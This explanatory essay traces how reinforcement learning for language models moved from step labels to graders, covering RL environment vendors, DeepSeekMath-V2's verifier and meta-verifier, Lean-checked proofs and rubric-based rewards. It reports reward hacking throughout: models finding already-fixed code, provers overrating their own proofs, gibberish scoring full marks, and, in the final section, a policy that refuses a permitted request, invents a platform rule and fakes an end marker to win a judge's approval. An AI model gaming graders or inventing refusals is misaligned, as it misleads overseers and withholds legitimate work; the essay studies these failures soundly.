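In October 2025, *Animals vs Ghosts* (Karpathy, 2025) responded to the Patel interview. Karpathy wrote that researchers at the leading laboratories routinely ask whether an idea is "bitter lesson pilled", meaning that it automatically benefits from added computation. They assume that language models are, so he was amused that Sutton was unsure. He also largely accepted Sutton's criticism, since people write the text for pre-training, curate the examples for fine-tuning and tune the mix of environments for reinforcement learning. He added that nobody has an algorithm that could learn from experience alone once released into the world.

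But Karpathy doubted that learning from scratch is a fair standard. AlphaZero did it only in a simple, closed game, which he called "essentially a harder version of tic tac toe", and animals don't do it at all. A newborn zebra can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes, which would be impossible if it had to start with random muscle movements. Most of what it needs comes from evolution. Developers can't rerun evolution, but they can pretrain models on the internet, which Karpathy called "our crappy evolution".

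The zebra example is a good argument for a rich starting point, but not for one made by people. Evolution had no demonstrations or step labels. It worked through the survival and reproduction of whole animals over an immense number of attempts, and it is hard to think of a purer outcome signal. Sutton could accept everything Karpathy wrote about zebras and still expect a starting point based on experience to beat one based on human text. He had told Patel that digital agents could begin from a copy of what earlier agents had learned, and that this would matter more than learning from people.

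Karpathy's stronger point is the practical one that the text already exists and the alternative does not yet. He sees the bitter lesson, with "double digit percent uncertainty", as an ideal to pursue but not necessarily reach. He suggests that language models are perhaps "practically" bitter lesson pilled, at least compared with much of what came before.

### Where the human work went

After developers dropped step labels, they needed people to describe success once for each task instead of marking the steps of every attempt. For a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and at companies that sell training environments, which are the settings in which a model acts, such as a code repository or a copy of Excel. Each task combines an instruction with a grader, usually automatic, that scores the attempt. In a copy of Airbnb, for instance,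 the task might be to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city on given dates, and the grader checks which listing the model returns.

In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis, Kourabi and Dylan Patel (2026) count more than 35 companies selling environments. Engineers build the software, while contracted doctors, lawyers and finance professionals devise tasks, write expected solutions and specify what should earn a reward. In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, the head of Mercor, a supplier, presents a legal environment that the company built with lawyers from top firms.

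Investors are also funding these suppliers. Bespoke Labs raised $40 million in July 2026, partly from insiders at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, according to Dina's *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* (2026). Shao's *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million* (2026) reports that Halluminate, which sells finance environments, raised $30 million and has four top US laboratories as customers. Chinese laboratories also buy from American suppliers, according to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*.

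| | Figure | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 | Insiders, to Barber and Denain |
| Copy of a website | About $20,000 | Kourabi and Patel |
| Faithful copy of a product such as Slack | About $300,000 | One insider, to Barber and Denain |
| Typical contract | Six to seven figures a quarter | Insiders, to Barber and Denain |
| Halluminate's annualized revenue | Mid-eight figures | The company, to Shao |
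| Anthropic's possible spending on environments over a year | More than $1 billion | The Information, September 2025 |
| Spending by the six largest Chinese laboratories with US data-labelling firms | About $500 million a year | Forbes, via EconoTimes |

The figures are rough. Sellers benefit when demand looks high, Anthropic had only discussed the $1 billion, and the Chinese figure covers much more than environments. But even $1 billion is small compared with computing costs. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI's computing for research and development will cost about $19 billion in 2026.

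Much of the work goes into the quality of tasks and graders. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named reward hacking as a top concern. A model asked to fix a bug may search the repository for a later version in which somebody already fixed it, and one founder said that it takes "many many iterations" to make a grader safe from such tricks. GRPO also needs a mix of successes and failures, so tasks must be neither too easy nor too hard. Several interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2% or 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. One suggested dropping a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time. If the model never solves a task, a person may have to attempt it to find out whether it is possible.

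Developers can automate some of this for code. Kourabi and Patel describe a pipeline called SWE-rebench, which started with 450,000 changes that programmers had proposed to public software projects. A language model worked out how to install each project, and a program ran the project's tests. The pipeline kept a task only if at least one test failed before the programmer's fix, all the failing tests passed afterwards, and the fix broke nothing else. This left 21,336 tasks, about 5% of the changes. Another method, SWE-smith, creates new tasks by inserting bugs into working code. DeepSeek trained a later model, V3.2, on 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub. At $200 to $2,000 each, that many commissioned tasks would have cost between $5 million and $49 million. Programmers did the underlying work for their own projects, so nobody had to commission it as training material.

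Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, predicted that laboratories would move away from generated tasks, because weak tasks waste the expensive computation spent on them. They estimated that computation as follows:

500,000 tokens per attempt × $15 per million tokens × 64 attempts = $480 per training run

$480 × 5 training runs = $2,400 per task

They concluded that laboratories would soon pay a few thousand dollars per task. Their company, Mechanize, sells hand-built environments. The estimate depends heavily on its assumptions. They took the 64 attempts from R1, but DeepSeek reports 16 per question for R1-Zero, which would reduce the total to $600. The 500,000 tokens were a projection for the following year, and the figure at the time was about 100,000. The prices Barber and Denain heard some months later were mostly below the prediction, but not far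 below it.

### What counts as success, and how to succeed

Every checker contains human knowledge, but this doesn't rule out training with checkers as an instance of the bitter lesson, because Sutton's own examples contain human knowledge too. Programmers gave their chess and Go programs the rules, including what counts as a win. In his 2019 essay, Sutton warns against building in a different kind of knowledge, ideas about how to play well. He told Dwarkesh Patel that the reward function is "arbitrary", and that in chess it is to win the game.

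A step label records a judgement about how to reach the answer, while an answer key specifies only what counts as success. Replacing step labels with checkers therefore removed the kind of knowledge Sutton warns about, at least where only the final answer matters.

One practical way to tell the two apart is to ask whether a checker would reward a good method its author had never thought of. The scoring rule in Go would, and so would a grader that only compares growth rates for a list of companies with the correct figures. A grader that compares a finished spreadsheet with an expert's version might not, if a good spreadsheet could look different, and the expert's method is then part of the definition of success. Software tests have the opposite weakness, because they accept new methods but leave out part of what an engineer would call success. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many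 solutions pass the tests but some are much better designed.

People also have to specify more for mathematics than for Go, because each problem needs its own reference answer, while one scoring rule covers every game of Go. They also supply knowledge about what to practise and how the world responds to an action.

| | Go by self-play | Mathematics with answer keys | Repairing software | Imitation office software |
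|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What counts as success** | One scoring rule | An answer for each problem | Tests for each repair | A grader for each task |
| **How the world responds** | Exact rules | Nothing outside the model's own text | Real code that runs | Engineers' copy of a product |
| **What to practise** | Games the program plays against itself | Problems that people collect | Past repairs, or bugs inserted by a program | Tasks that experts devise |
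| **How to succeed** | Learned from play | Human text, then practice | Human text, then practice | Human text, then practice, sometimes with expert solutions |

The row on practice shows a large difference between AlphaZero and reasoning models. A program that plays itself always has an opponent of about its own strength, so the difficulty rises as the program improves. A developer training a language model has to find harder problems. The choice of problems determines much of what the model learns, though it does not dictate how to solve them. Karpathy had this choice in mind when he mentioned the environment mix that engineers tune by hand.

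### Are thousands of environments a general method?

The learning algorithm is general, since GRPO can use a score from an olympiad problem or an expense report in the same way, but the supply of tasks is less general. Javed's question about the engineers' vacation shows the difference. If DeepSeek's engineers had left R1-Zero running on a fixed set of problems, it would have improved until it solved each one always or never, and then every advantage would have been zero. AlphaZero could have kept generating new games to learn from by playing itself.

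Even so, graders use human labour much more efficiently than step labels do, because a grader can score any number of attempts while a step label applies to only one. A $2,000 task costs $6.25 per attempt over the 320 attempts that Erdil and colleagues assume (64 in each of five runs), and would cost two cents per attempt over 100,000. A developer can therefore use more computation on a task without paying for more human work, until the model masters the task and further attempts teach it nothing. Then someone has to supply a new and probably harder task.

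The general-methods reading depends on whether this human work grows more slowly than computation. Erdil and colleagues predict that spending on the two will rise in proportion. If they are right, expert labour will limit progress again, as it did with step labels, and this would count against the reading. The automated pipelines for code are evidence for it, but code is unusually favourable because programmers already write tests and publish their fixes.

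How far the training transfers also matters. If practice in a few thousand environments improves a model at other kinds of work too, the environments are much like any other training data for a general learner. But developers are encoding human expertise field by field if they have to build environments for every occupation, which Sutton's essay warned about. One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to make but transfer less well to other abilities. The demand for finance environments also suggests that laboratories are not relying on transfer alone, although they might just want faster progress in a lucrative field. Sutton would presumably expect hand-built environments to help for some years, until agents that find their own tasks do better.

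The market also fits the checker reading poorly. Office work mostly came without checkers, so on that reading developers should have gone back to scoring steps. Instead, laboratories have paid people to build graders for finished work. Contractors still do some of the older kind of labelling, marking model outputs and explaining the errors. But laboratories could often buy a missing checker, provided that an expert could specify in advance what a correct result would look like.

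## Mathematical proofs: when the final answer is not enough

A proof problem already states the conclusion, so a proof can only be graded on its argument. For this reason, DeepSeek left proofs out of R1's training, which graded responses by matching their final answers.

Invalid reasoning can also produce a correct numerical answer. A careless student simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two 6s and gets 1/4. The answer is right, but the same rule turns 12/24 into 1/4 instead of 1/2. An answer matcher gives the first calculation full marks, so training would make the false rule more likely until it led to wrong answers on other problems.

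Checking that a proof ends with the required conclusion provides no information about whether the proof is valid. Suppose a model makes two attempts to prove that the sum of two odd numbers is always even.

1. 3 + 5 = 8, 7 + 9 = 16 and 11 + 21 = 32, so the sum of two odd numbers is always even.
2. Any two odd numbers have the form 2a + 1 and 2b + 1. Their sum is 2(a + b + 1), so it is always even.

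Both attempts reach the required conclusion, but only the second proves it. A program that checked only the conclusion would accept both, along with an attempt that merely repeated the question.

### A judge trained on experts' scores

Ten months after R1, DeepSeek published a method for training a model to write proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. By then, final-answer rewards had taken models to near-perfect scores on competitions such as AIME. But *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo et al., 2025) reports that such models still often wrote invalid proofs and often approved proofs with obvious flaws. Approving flawed proofs is especially serious for open problems, which have no reference solution to check against. People can find mistakes in a proof without a reference solution, so the team trained a model, called a verifier, to do the same.

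The team collected 17,503 problems from the Art of Problem Solving website, favouring olympiads and recent problems that explicitly asked for proofs. An existing DeepSeek model wrote proofs and revised them over several rounds. Mathematical experts then scored a random sample of the proofs, giving 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to one with minor errors or omitted details, and 0 to one with a fatal error or serious gap.

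The verifier reads a problem and a proof, lists any faults and predicts the score. It learned by reinforcement learning with this reward:

verifier's reward = format × (1 − |predicted score − expert's score|)

The format term is 1 if the response has the required parts and 0 otherwise. If the expert scored a proof 0, the verifier receives 1 for predicting 0, 0.5 for predicting 0.5, and 0 for predicting 1.

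The experts scored whole proofs, whereas the annotators for PRM800K labeled individual steps. The verifier is therefore an ORM in form, since it gives one number to a finished attempt. But that number depends on whether the steps are sound, so the verifier judges the reasoning, which an answer matcher cannot do.

### A second judge for invented faults

A verifier can earn this reward by predicting the right score for the wrong reason, like the student with 16/64. Suppose an expert scores a proof 0 because line 6 divides by zero. A verifier that predicts 0 but cites a nonexistent mistake in line 2 still earns the full reward.

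To close the loophole, experts also graded a set of the verifier's written analyses, and the team trained a second judge, the meta-verifier, on those grades. The meta-verifier checks whether the faults in an analysis exist and whether they justify the score. Its own score then multiplies the verifier's reward:

verifier's reward = format × (1 − |predicted score − expert's score|) × meta-verifier's score

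The meta-verifier gives an analysis 0 if all the faults it reports are invented and 0.5 if only some are. If they are all real, the analysis gets 1 unless it contains some other error. The meta-verifier does not check for faults that the verifier missed, and its instructions are to accept an analysis that reports no faults, even when the proof has obvious errors. The other part of the reward handles this case, because a verifier that gives 1 to a proof that should score 0 gets no reward.

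On proofs held out from training, the average quality of the analyses, as scored by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the predicted scores remained as accurate as before. However, the verifier had trained on the meta-verifier's scores, so new grades from experts would have been stronger evidence of improvement.

### How the prover and the verifier improve together

The team then trained a prover with GRPO, using the verifier's score as the reward. When the researchers asked the prover to write a proof and assess it in one response, it tended to call the proof correct even if the verifier could easily find flaws. They therefore made honest self-assessment part of the reward:

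prover's reward = 0.76 × proof's score + 0.24 × self-assessment's score

The self-assessment's score is calculated like the verifier's reward, except that the verifier's score for the proof takes the place of the expert's. With the required format, the possibilities include these:

| Score the proof deserves | What the prover reports | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No faults, score 1 | 0.76 + 0.24 = 1.00 |
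| 0.5 | The real fault, score 0.5 | 0.38 + 0.24 = 0.62 |
| 0.5 | No faults, score 1 | 0.38 + 0.12 = 0.50 |
| 0 | The real fault, score 0 | 0 + 0.24 = 0.24 |
| 0 | No faults, score 1 | 0 + 0 = 0 |

The prover gets more reward for admitting an error than for hiding it, and the most for fixing it. This encourages it to look for errors before it finishes.

As the prover improved, its remaining mistakes became subtler and the verifier began to miss some of them. Retraining the verifier required scores for these harder proofs, which took experts longer and longer to produce. The team first sped up the work by having experts review faults that the verifier had suggested. But reviewing suggested faults is the meta-verifier's task, and it is easier than finding them from scratch, so the team automated the whole procedure:

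1. The verifier analyses each new proof many times.
2. Several meta-verification runs assess each analysis that reports a fault, and the analysis counts only if a majority confirm it.
3. If enough confirmed analyses give the proof its lowest score, that score becomes the label. If no reported fault survives, the label is 1. In unclear cases, the team discards the proof or sends it to experts.

Running a weak verifier repeatedly can make it more reliable. If one analysis has a 10% chance of catching a subtle error, the chance that at least one of 32 catches it is about 97% (1 − 0.9³²), assuming the misses are independent. But if the verifier cannot recognise a certain kind of error, more analyses will not catch it, and the prover can learn to make it.

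In the last two rounds of training, the automated procedure replaced human labelling entirely. Shao and colleagues say that its labels agreed well with expert judgement, but give no figures. The work was split between people and computation as follows.

| Part of the work | Who or what supplied it |
|---|---|
| Problems | People who set competitions |
| Scoring standard | DeepSeek's researchers |
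| First scores for proofs and for analyses | Mathematical experts |
| Reward for each attempt by the prover | The verifier |
| New labels in the last two rounds | Repeated verification and meta-verification |
| Marks for the final competition proofs | Mathematical experts |

### Competition results

For the hardest problems, the team also used a great deal of computation after training. The final model, which could write and judge proofs, began with 64 proofs of each problem and analysed each proof 64 times. In each round, it took the 64 best proofs and wrote eight revisions of each, guided by the faults it had found. It stopped when a proof passed all 64 analyses or after 16 rounds, which could produce up to 8,192 revisions.

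Experts graded the highest-scoring proofs. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, it solved four problems and received partial credit on a fifth. Both results were at gold-medal level. On the 2024 Putnam, a North American competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human competitor scored 90.

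The team also reported that its model outperformed GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 easier problems. That comparison is less convincing because DeepSeek's own verifier did the grading, and only DeepSeek's model had been trained on that verifier's scores.

The most useful result for the dispute over rewards is that the verifier was still informative after the prover had trained against it. Every problem that experts considered fully solved had a proof that passed all 64 of the model's own analyses, and on the others the model usually pointed out real faults in its proofs. R1's helpfulness judge, by contrast, became unreliable within hundreds of training steps. Regular retraining of the verifier may explain the difference, but the team did not test the prover against a fixed verifier.

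### Proofs that a program can check

Lean is a programming language for mathematics in which a program can check every inference. The proof about odd numbers takes one statement and one command:

```
theorem odd_add_odd (a b : Nat) :
    (2*a + 1) + (2*b + 1) = 2*(a + b + 1) := by omega
```

The text before `:=` is the statement to be proved for all natural numbers a and b. The command `omega` constructs a proof by simple arithmetic. Lean's kernel, a small program that all Lean proofs must pass, then checks the result. The attempt with three examples would fail because checking particular numbers doesn't prove the general statement.

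A proof in Lean either compiles or does not, which gives an outcome reward of 1 or 0. But it compiles only if every inference is valid:

reward = 1 if step 1 is valid and step 2 is valid and … and the last step is valid; otherwise 0

So the outcome reward also checks every step. A proof with a false step is rejected even if its result is correct, unlike in the 16/64 example, and no one has to judge the argument. Yang and colleagues therefore group formal acceptance of a proof with game results and code execution, as signals that come from an environment rather than human evaluation.

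Checking every step still leaves the problem of credit assignment, because a proof with one invalid inference among a hundred gets the same reward of 0 as nonsense. Lean reports where a proof breaks, and developers can turn these reports into step rewards. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) pursues this idea. But Lean checks only whether a step is valid, so it accepts adding zero to both sides of an equation just as it accepts the key idea of the proof. The PRM800K annotators looked for progress as well as validity.

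AlphaProof, the Google DeepMind system that Silver and Sutton cited, was trained using Lean's checks of its proofs. Writing problems in Lean by hand is very slow, so DeepMind fine-tuned a version of its Gemini language model to translate about a million problems, from middle-school exercises to olympiad questions, as *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains. With many versions of each, AlphaProof had some 80 million formal problems to practise on. It searched for proofs and learned from those that Lean accepted. The translated problems came without proofs, and no person graded the individual steps of AlphaProof's own.

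Mistranslated problems do less harm in this kind of training than wrong answers do in an answer key. A proof of a mistranslated problem is still valid and still useful practice, whereas a wrong answer key rewards mistakes.

For especially hard problems, AlphaProof kept learning during the test. It generated variants of the problem and ran a new round of reinforcement learning on only those variants, again using Lean to check its attempts. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) credits it with silver-medal performance at the 2024 IMO, where it and a separate geometry system solved four of the six problems. Shao and colleagues note that this took intensive computation.

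Lean systems then improved quickly. Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11 of the 12 problems on the 2025 Putnam, and AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent solved all 12. Another system, Aristotle, reached gold-medal level at the 2025 IMO using Monte Carlo tree search, which DeepSeek could not get to work for R1. A likely reason it worked in Lean is that Lean shows exactly what remains to be proved after each step, which gives the search well-defined positions, as in Go.

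### The computer-checked proofs of 2026

In 2026, AI systems went from solving competition problems to solving famous open ones. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, recounts what happened from May to November. OpenAI resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture and then the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids, and in October it released 706 results at once. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis concerns the zeros of a function that helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur.

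The two best-known proofs used Lean differently. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a written proof by an internal system together with a Lean version. According to OpenAI's account, which Willison (2026) quotes in a post with the same title, the system found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, then spent 17 hours on formalization and verification. Alpöge, by contrast, published only 17 million lines of Lean, without an ordinary paper.

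Mathematicians established within about a day that the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis was correct. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Andrew Sutherland of MIT recorded that all 175,187 modules compiled without errors. One independent checker verified the full proof in about 28 minutes. Meanwhile, mathematicians were still working through a rival 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI and shared with some of them months earlier. A reward that depends on reading such a draft is much harder to scale than one that depends on running a program.

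People still have to check that a Lean proof proves the right statement, because a valid proof of the wrong one is useless. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities explain that they isolated the statement, which experts had already vetted, and used two tools to confirm that Alpöge had proved exactly that. They also ran several independent checkers in case one had a bug. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Breitner describes a spike that year in newly found bugs in Lean's kernel and other checkers, and a worry that AI agents might exploit such a bug instead of writing the proof. He had not seen an agent try this without being asked to. But reinforcement learning would reward a policy for using such a bug if it stumbled on one. Two of the programs that checked the Riemann proof come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof.

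Much less is public about how the companies trained these models. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* dates the start of training for its internal model to 28 August, four days before the Navier–Stokes agents started. A run that short probably built on an earlier model, and the date does not show what produced the mathematical ability. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced summaries of the model's reasoning, estimates of the computation and statistics on attempted problems alongside the October results, but described no training method. Anthropic does not appear to have disclosed how it trained Claude to write such proofs either.

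It is also partly unclear what data the model was trained on. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University who had worked on Navier–Stokes with Alpöge, said he asked OpenAI whether it had trained the model on the pair's sessions with Codex, its programming tool, and got no answer. OpenAI later wrote that the researchers and agents had not seen the pair's work before its release, but that it could not rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped improve its models.

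The models behind these proofs may have learned from matched answers, trained judges, Lean's proof checks, step rewards or some combination. The proofs are excellent evidence of what AI can now do in mathematics, but they do not support one reading of the move to outcome rewards over the other. Although newer systems have overtaken DeepSeekMath-V2 and AlphaProof, these two are more useful here because their developers described the training.

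### Judging the reasoning without labelling the steps

The checker reading was right that answer matching would not be enough. To train a model to write proofs in ordinary language, DeepSeek hired experts to judge arguments and built a reward that depended on whether the reasoning was sound. More computation alone would not have solved the problem, because extra attempts don't help if the program grading them can't distinguish a proof from an argument that only checks three examples.

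But on the checker reading, step-by-step grading should also have returned for proofs in ordinary prose, and in DeepSeekMath-V2 it did not. The verifier examined the steps, but the prover got one score for its proof and another for its self-assessment. GRPO applied the combined reward to the whole attempt, as in R1. Humans provided the first scores, and computation later took over the labelling, which is close to the pattern Sutton describes, but within a single project.

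AlphaProof is weaker evidence for choosing between the two readings, because Lean is a nearly ideal checker and both readings predict that an outcome reward will work. AlphaProof shows that developers can sometimes make a task checkable by translating it into a formal language, but this works only for mathematics and some kinds of software, not for judging whether a legal argument or a business plan is good.

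DeepSeekMath-V2 is therefore the more informative case, but it has two important limits. First, Shao and colleagues did not train a comparable prover on step scores, so their results show that scores for whole proofs were sufficient, not that they were better than step scores. Second, the experts' standard was unusually clear, because mathematicians largely agree on what makes a proof valid and a second judge can check a claimed fault by looking at the relevant line.

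## Open-ended tasks: model judges and rubrics

Readers agree much less about what makes a good story than mathematicians do about what makes a valid proof, and a doctor can answer the same question well in several ways. Much of what people ask of language models is like this. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 56.4% of real use involves open-ended writing such as fiction, advice and explanations.

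### The case that progress ends where checking ends

In November 2024, two months after OpenAI released o1, Aidan McLaughlin argued in *The Problem with Reasoners* that reasoning models like it would improve only where answers are easy to check. Reinforcement learning works best with clear and frequent rewards, which most work does not provide. If practice in mathematics and code did not improve performance on other tasks, better reasoning models alone would leave AI at GPT-4's level in corporate strategy, philosophy and essay feedback.

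McLaughlin thought the evidence already pointed that way. Besides o1-preview's weakness at some language tasks, he noted that the smaller o1-mini did only about as well as the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo on a test of emotional understanding. He also asked a preview of DeepSeek's R1 for a haiku, and its reasoning looked no different from that of an ordinary model told to think step by step. The haiku is a weaker example than he intended. Its first two lines have 6 and 8 syllables instead of 5 and 7. A program with a pronunciation dictionary could detect that mistake, so DeepSeek could have trained the model to avoid it.

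In 2025, Wei called the link between checking and training "verifier's law". The law includes the prediction that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. He expected much less where checking is slow. For example, anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in seconds, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years. Wei also pointed out that people can make some tasks easier to check by preparing, as when a programmer writes thorough tests before anyone attempts the problem.

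In November 2025, Karpathy compared AI with the computers of the 1980s. The best predictor of whether those computers could take over a job was whether someone could specify the work as fixed rules, as with typing or bookkeeping. For AI, he argued, the best predictor is whether the result can be verified automatically, which requires fresh starts, many attempts and an automatic reward. Essays meet the first two conditions, since a model can easily write thousands of versions, but they lack an automatic reward. One of Karpathy's examples of a verifiable goal is the time people spend watching videos, which shows that an automatic reward need not measure anything worthwhile.

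These arguments together form the fullest version of the checker reading, which holds that training on checkable tasks does little to improve performance on other tasks, and that substitutes for a checker become unreliable once a policy trains against them. Developers would therefore have to divide the judgement into parts small enough to trust, including individual steps.

A forum reply to McLaughlin, *the problem with reasoners by aidan mclaughin*, objected that automatic verdicts do not have to be very reliable, because a model can use its evaluations to improve its first guesses as long as the evaluations are slightly better than the guesses.

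### How a rubric becomes a reward

When a task has no checker, developers usually use a model judge instead. In the simplest setup, the judge reads an answer and scores it from 1 to 10. Developers can also give it a reference answer for comparison, have it choose between two answers, or supply a rubric. A judge meets several of Wei's conditions for easy training, since it works fast, grades many answers at once and can rank them. But its scores are noisy, and it cannot make people agree on which answers are good.

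Gunjal, Wang and colleagues at the data company Scale AI trained models on rubrics for medicine and science (*Rubrics as Rewards*, 2025). One of their questions is how much sodium bicarbonate a 50-year-old man with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. A formula gives the amount for full correction as 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 milliequivalents (mEq), where 40 measures the imbalance and 65 is his weight in kilograms. The reference answer recommends only about 150 mEq at first, because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky.

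Training on such a question works as follows.

1. A strong model reads the question and the reference answer and writes a list of criteria. It labels each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid.
2. The policy, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, writes 16 answers.
3. A judge, GPT-4o-mini, decides for each answer which criteria it meets.
4. A program adds up the weights of those criteria and divides by the total weight.
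5. GRPO converts the 16 rewards into advantages, just as it does with a checker's verdicts.

The rubric for this question has seven criteria, but five are enough to show the calculation. Suppose the policy writes three kinds of answer. A complete answer works through the formula, recommends 150 mEq and explains why. A reckless answer recommends all 780 mEq and warns about the risks. A brief answer says only to give about 150 mEq over four hours and test again.

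| Criterion | Weight | Complete | Reckless | Brief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 1.0 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 1.0 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 0.7 | Yes | No | No |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Does not give the full dose without mentioning the risk | 0.9 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
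| **Reward** | | 4.3 / 4.3 = 1.00 | 2.6 / 4.3 = 0.60 | 1.9 / 4.3 = 0.44 |

The reckless answer could harm the patient, yet it scores higher than the brief one. If a group contained only these two answers, in equal numbers, GRPO would give them advantages of +1 and −1, and training would make the reckless answer more likely. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) traces this problem to the weighted sum, which lets easy criteria make up for a missed critical one. One alternative is to give credit for a set of criteria only if the answer meets all of them. Gunjal and colleagues also tried having the judge read the whole rubric and give a single score from 1 to 10, which worked better overall than adding up fixed weights.

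Several of these criteria concern the reasoning steps, but the policy still gets a single score for the finished answer. A rubric used this way is therefore an outcome reward, and the growing use of such rubrics does not by itself show that process rewards are returning. Gunjal and colleagues describe RLVR as a special case of their method in which the rubric's only criterion is that the answer is correct.

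Some newer rubrics come closer to process supervision. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), these rubrics penalise spurious steps in mathematical solutions that an answer matcher would accept. But if the penalty only lowers the score of the whole solution, the policy still has to learn which step caused it, as DeepSeek's prover had to learn from the grades on its proofs.

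### Results with rubrics

Gunjal and colleagues tested their medical models on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. In one experiment, they trained on about 3,500 of the conversations and tested on 1,000 others.

| How the model learned | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's score from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
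| The same, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubrics that a model wrote without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Rubrics that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubrics that a model wrote from reference answers | 35.9% |

Model-written rubrics did about as well as physicians' rubrics, provided the model had seen a good answer. This partly fits the general-methods reading, in which computation replaces hand-written criteria. But the rubrics drew on expert knowledge in the reference answers, and rubrics written without those answers were hardly better than a single score based on a reference answer. In the main comparison, GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training rewards and graded the test, so some of the improvement could come from learning what that judge scores highly.

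Motwani and colleagues set out to train a model without a stronger judge or any human ratings. The judge was a frozen copy of the original model, and it only had to decide which of two answers was better on a given criterion. For each prompt, the policy wrote eight answers, which make 28 pairs. A story that won five of its seven comparisons on plot got a plot score of 5/7, or about 0.71.

They also introduced the criteria one at a time. When they trained a model on a single criterion, its performance on that criterion kept rising, but the overall quality of its stories peaked after about 100 steps and then fell. In the full method, they therefore added a new criterion every 100 steps and gave it half the weight:

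reward = ½ × win rate on the newest criterion + ½ × average win rate on the older ones

They compared versions of the method on short stories and on HealthBench, using a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. The story column shows how often GPT-5.2 preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's.

| Reward | Stories preferred | Improvement on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rubric, absolute scores | 57.5% | 8.3% |
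| Fixed rubric, comparisons between answers | 69.6% | not reported |
| Criteria in stages, absolute scores | 55.7% | 13.4% |
| Criteria in stages, comparisons between answers | 73.9% | 14.6% |
| Separate rubric for each question | not reported | 13.5% |

Comparing answers accounted for most of the improvement in stories, while adding criteria in stages accounted for most of it in health advice. Motwani and colleagues suggest this is because health criteria are easier to verify. A judge can check fairly reliably whether an answer lists all of a drug's side effects, but it has trouble scoring a plot.

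Their best evidence comes from three professional annotators, who each compared 500 pairs of stories and on average preferred the trained model's story 70.5% of the time. The annotators compared the trained model only with the original, so their choices do not show how much better this method is than a fixed rubric. The improvement was also limited, since GPT-5.2 still preferred stories from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model without this training to the trained model's stories 72.1% of the time, down from 98.2% before the training.

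Here the policy learned to write better stories than the model that judged it, because that model could recognise a better story more easily than it could write one. McLaughlin had worried that a student trained on a teacher's grades could never surpass the teacher, but the forum reply had predicted that it could, for the same reason. The result also fits the general-methods reading, since the win rate rose with model size, from 54.6% at 0.6 billion parameters to 75.2% at 14 billion. But people wrote the criteria, and training could not reward a quality that the judge failed to recognise.

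### Full marks for nonsense

In his podcast interview with Patel, Karpathy described training a model to solve mathematics problems, with another model judging its solutions. The reward suddenly jumped to its maximum, as if the model had learned to solve every problem. But its solutions began sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh", and the judge gave them full marks. The judge had never seen such text in training, and the model had found a string that happened to score highly.

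*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives a much more detailed account. The researchers treated gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, as the standard of quality. It scored answers to a wide range of requests on a scale from 0 to 9, and they trained smaller Qwen models on about 164,000 examples to reproduce its scores. Some of these judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first. The researchers then trained policies for up to 1,200 steps, using the judges' scores as rewards, and had gpt-oss-120b grade the results.

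Judges that scored immediately were easy to exploit. The policies earned nearly perfect scores from their own judge, while their grades from gpt-oss-120b eventually fell. Larger judges only delayed the problem, and rubrics written by gpt-oss-120b did not prevent it.

Policies trained with reasoning judges kept earning higher grades from gpt-oss-120b, but when the researchers read the answers, they found that the grades were misleading. Asked for at least 350 words on which habits to change, one policy refused and claimed that platform rules forbade it. It then wrote a false marker for the end of the response, praised its own refusal and invented a rule against exactly that request. The researchers inspected about 100 of its answers and found the same strategy throughout.

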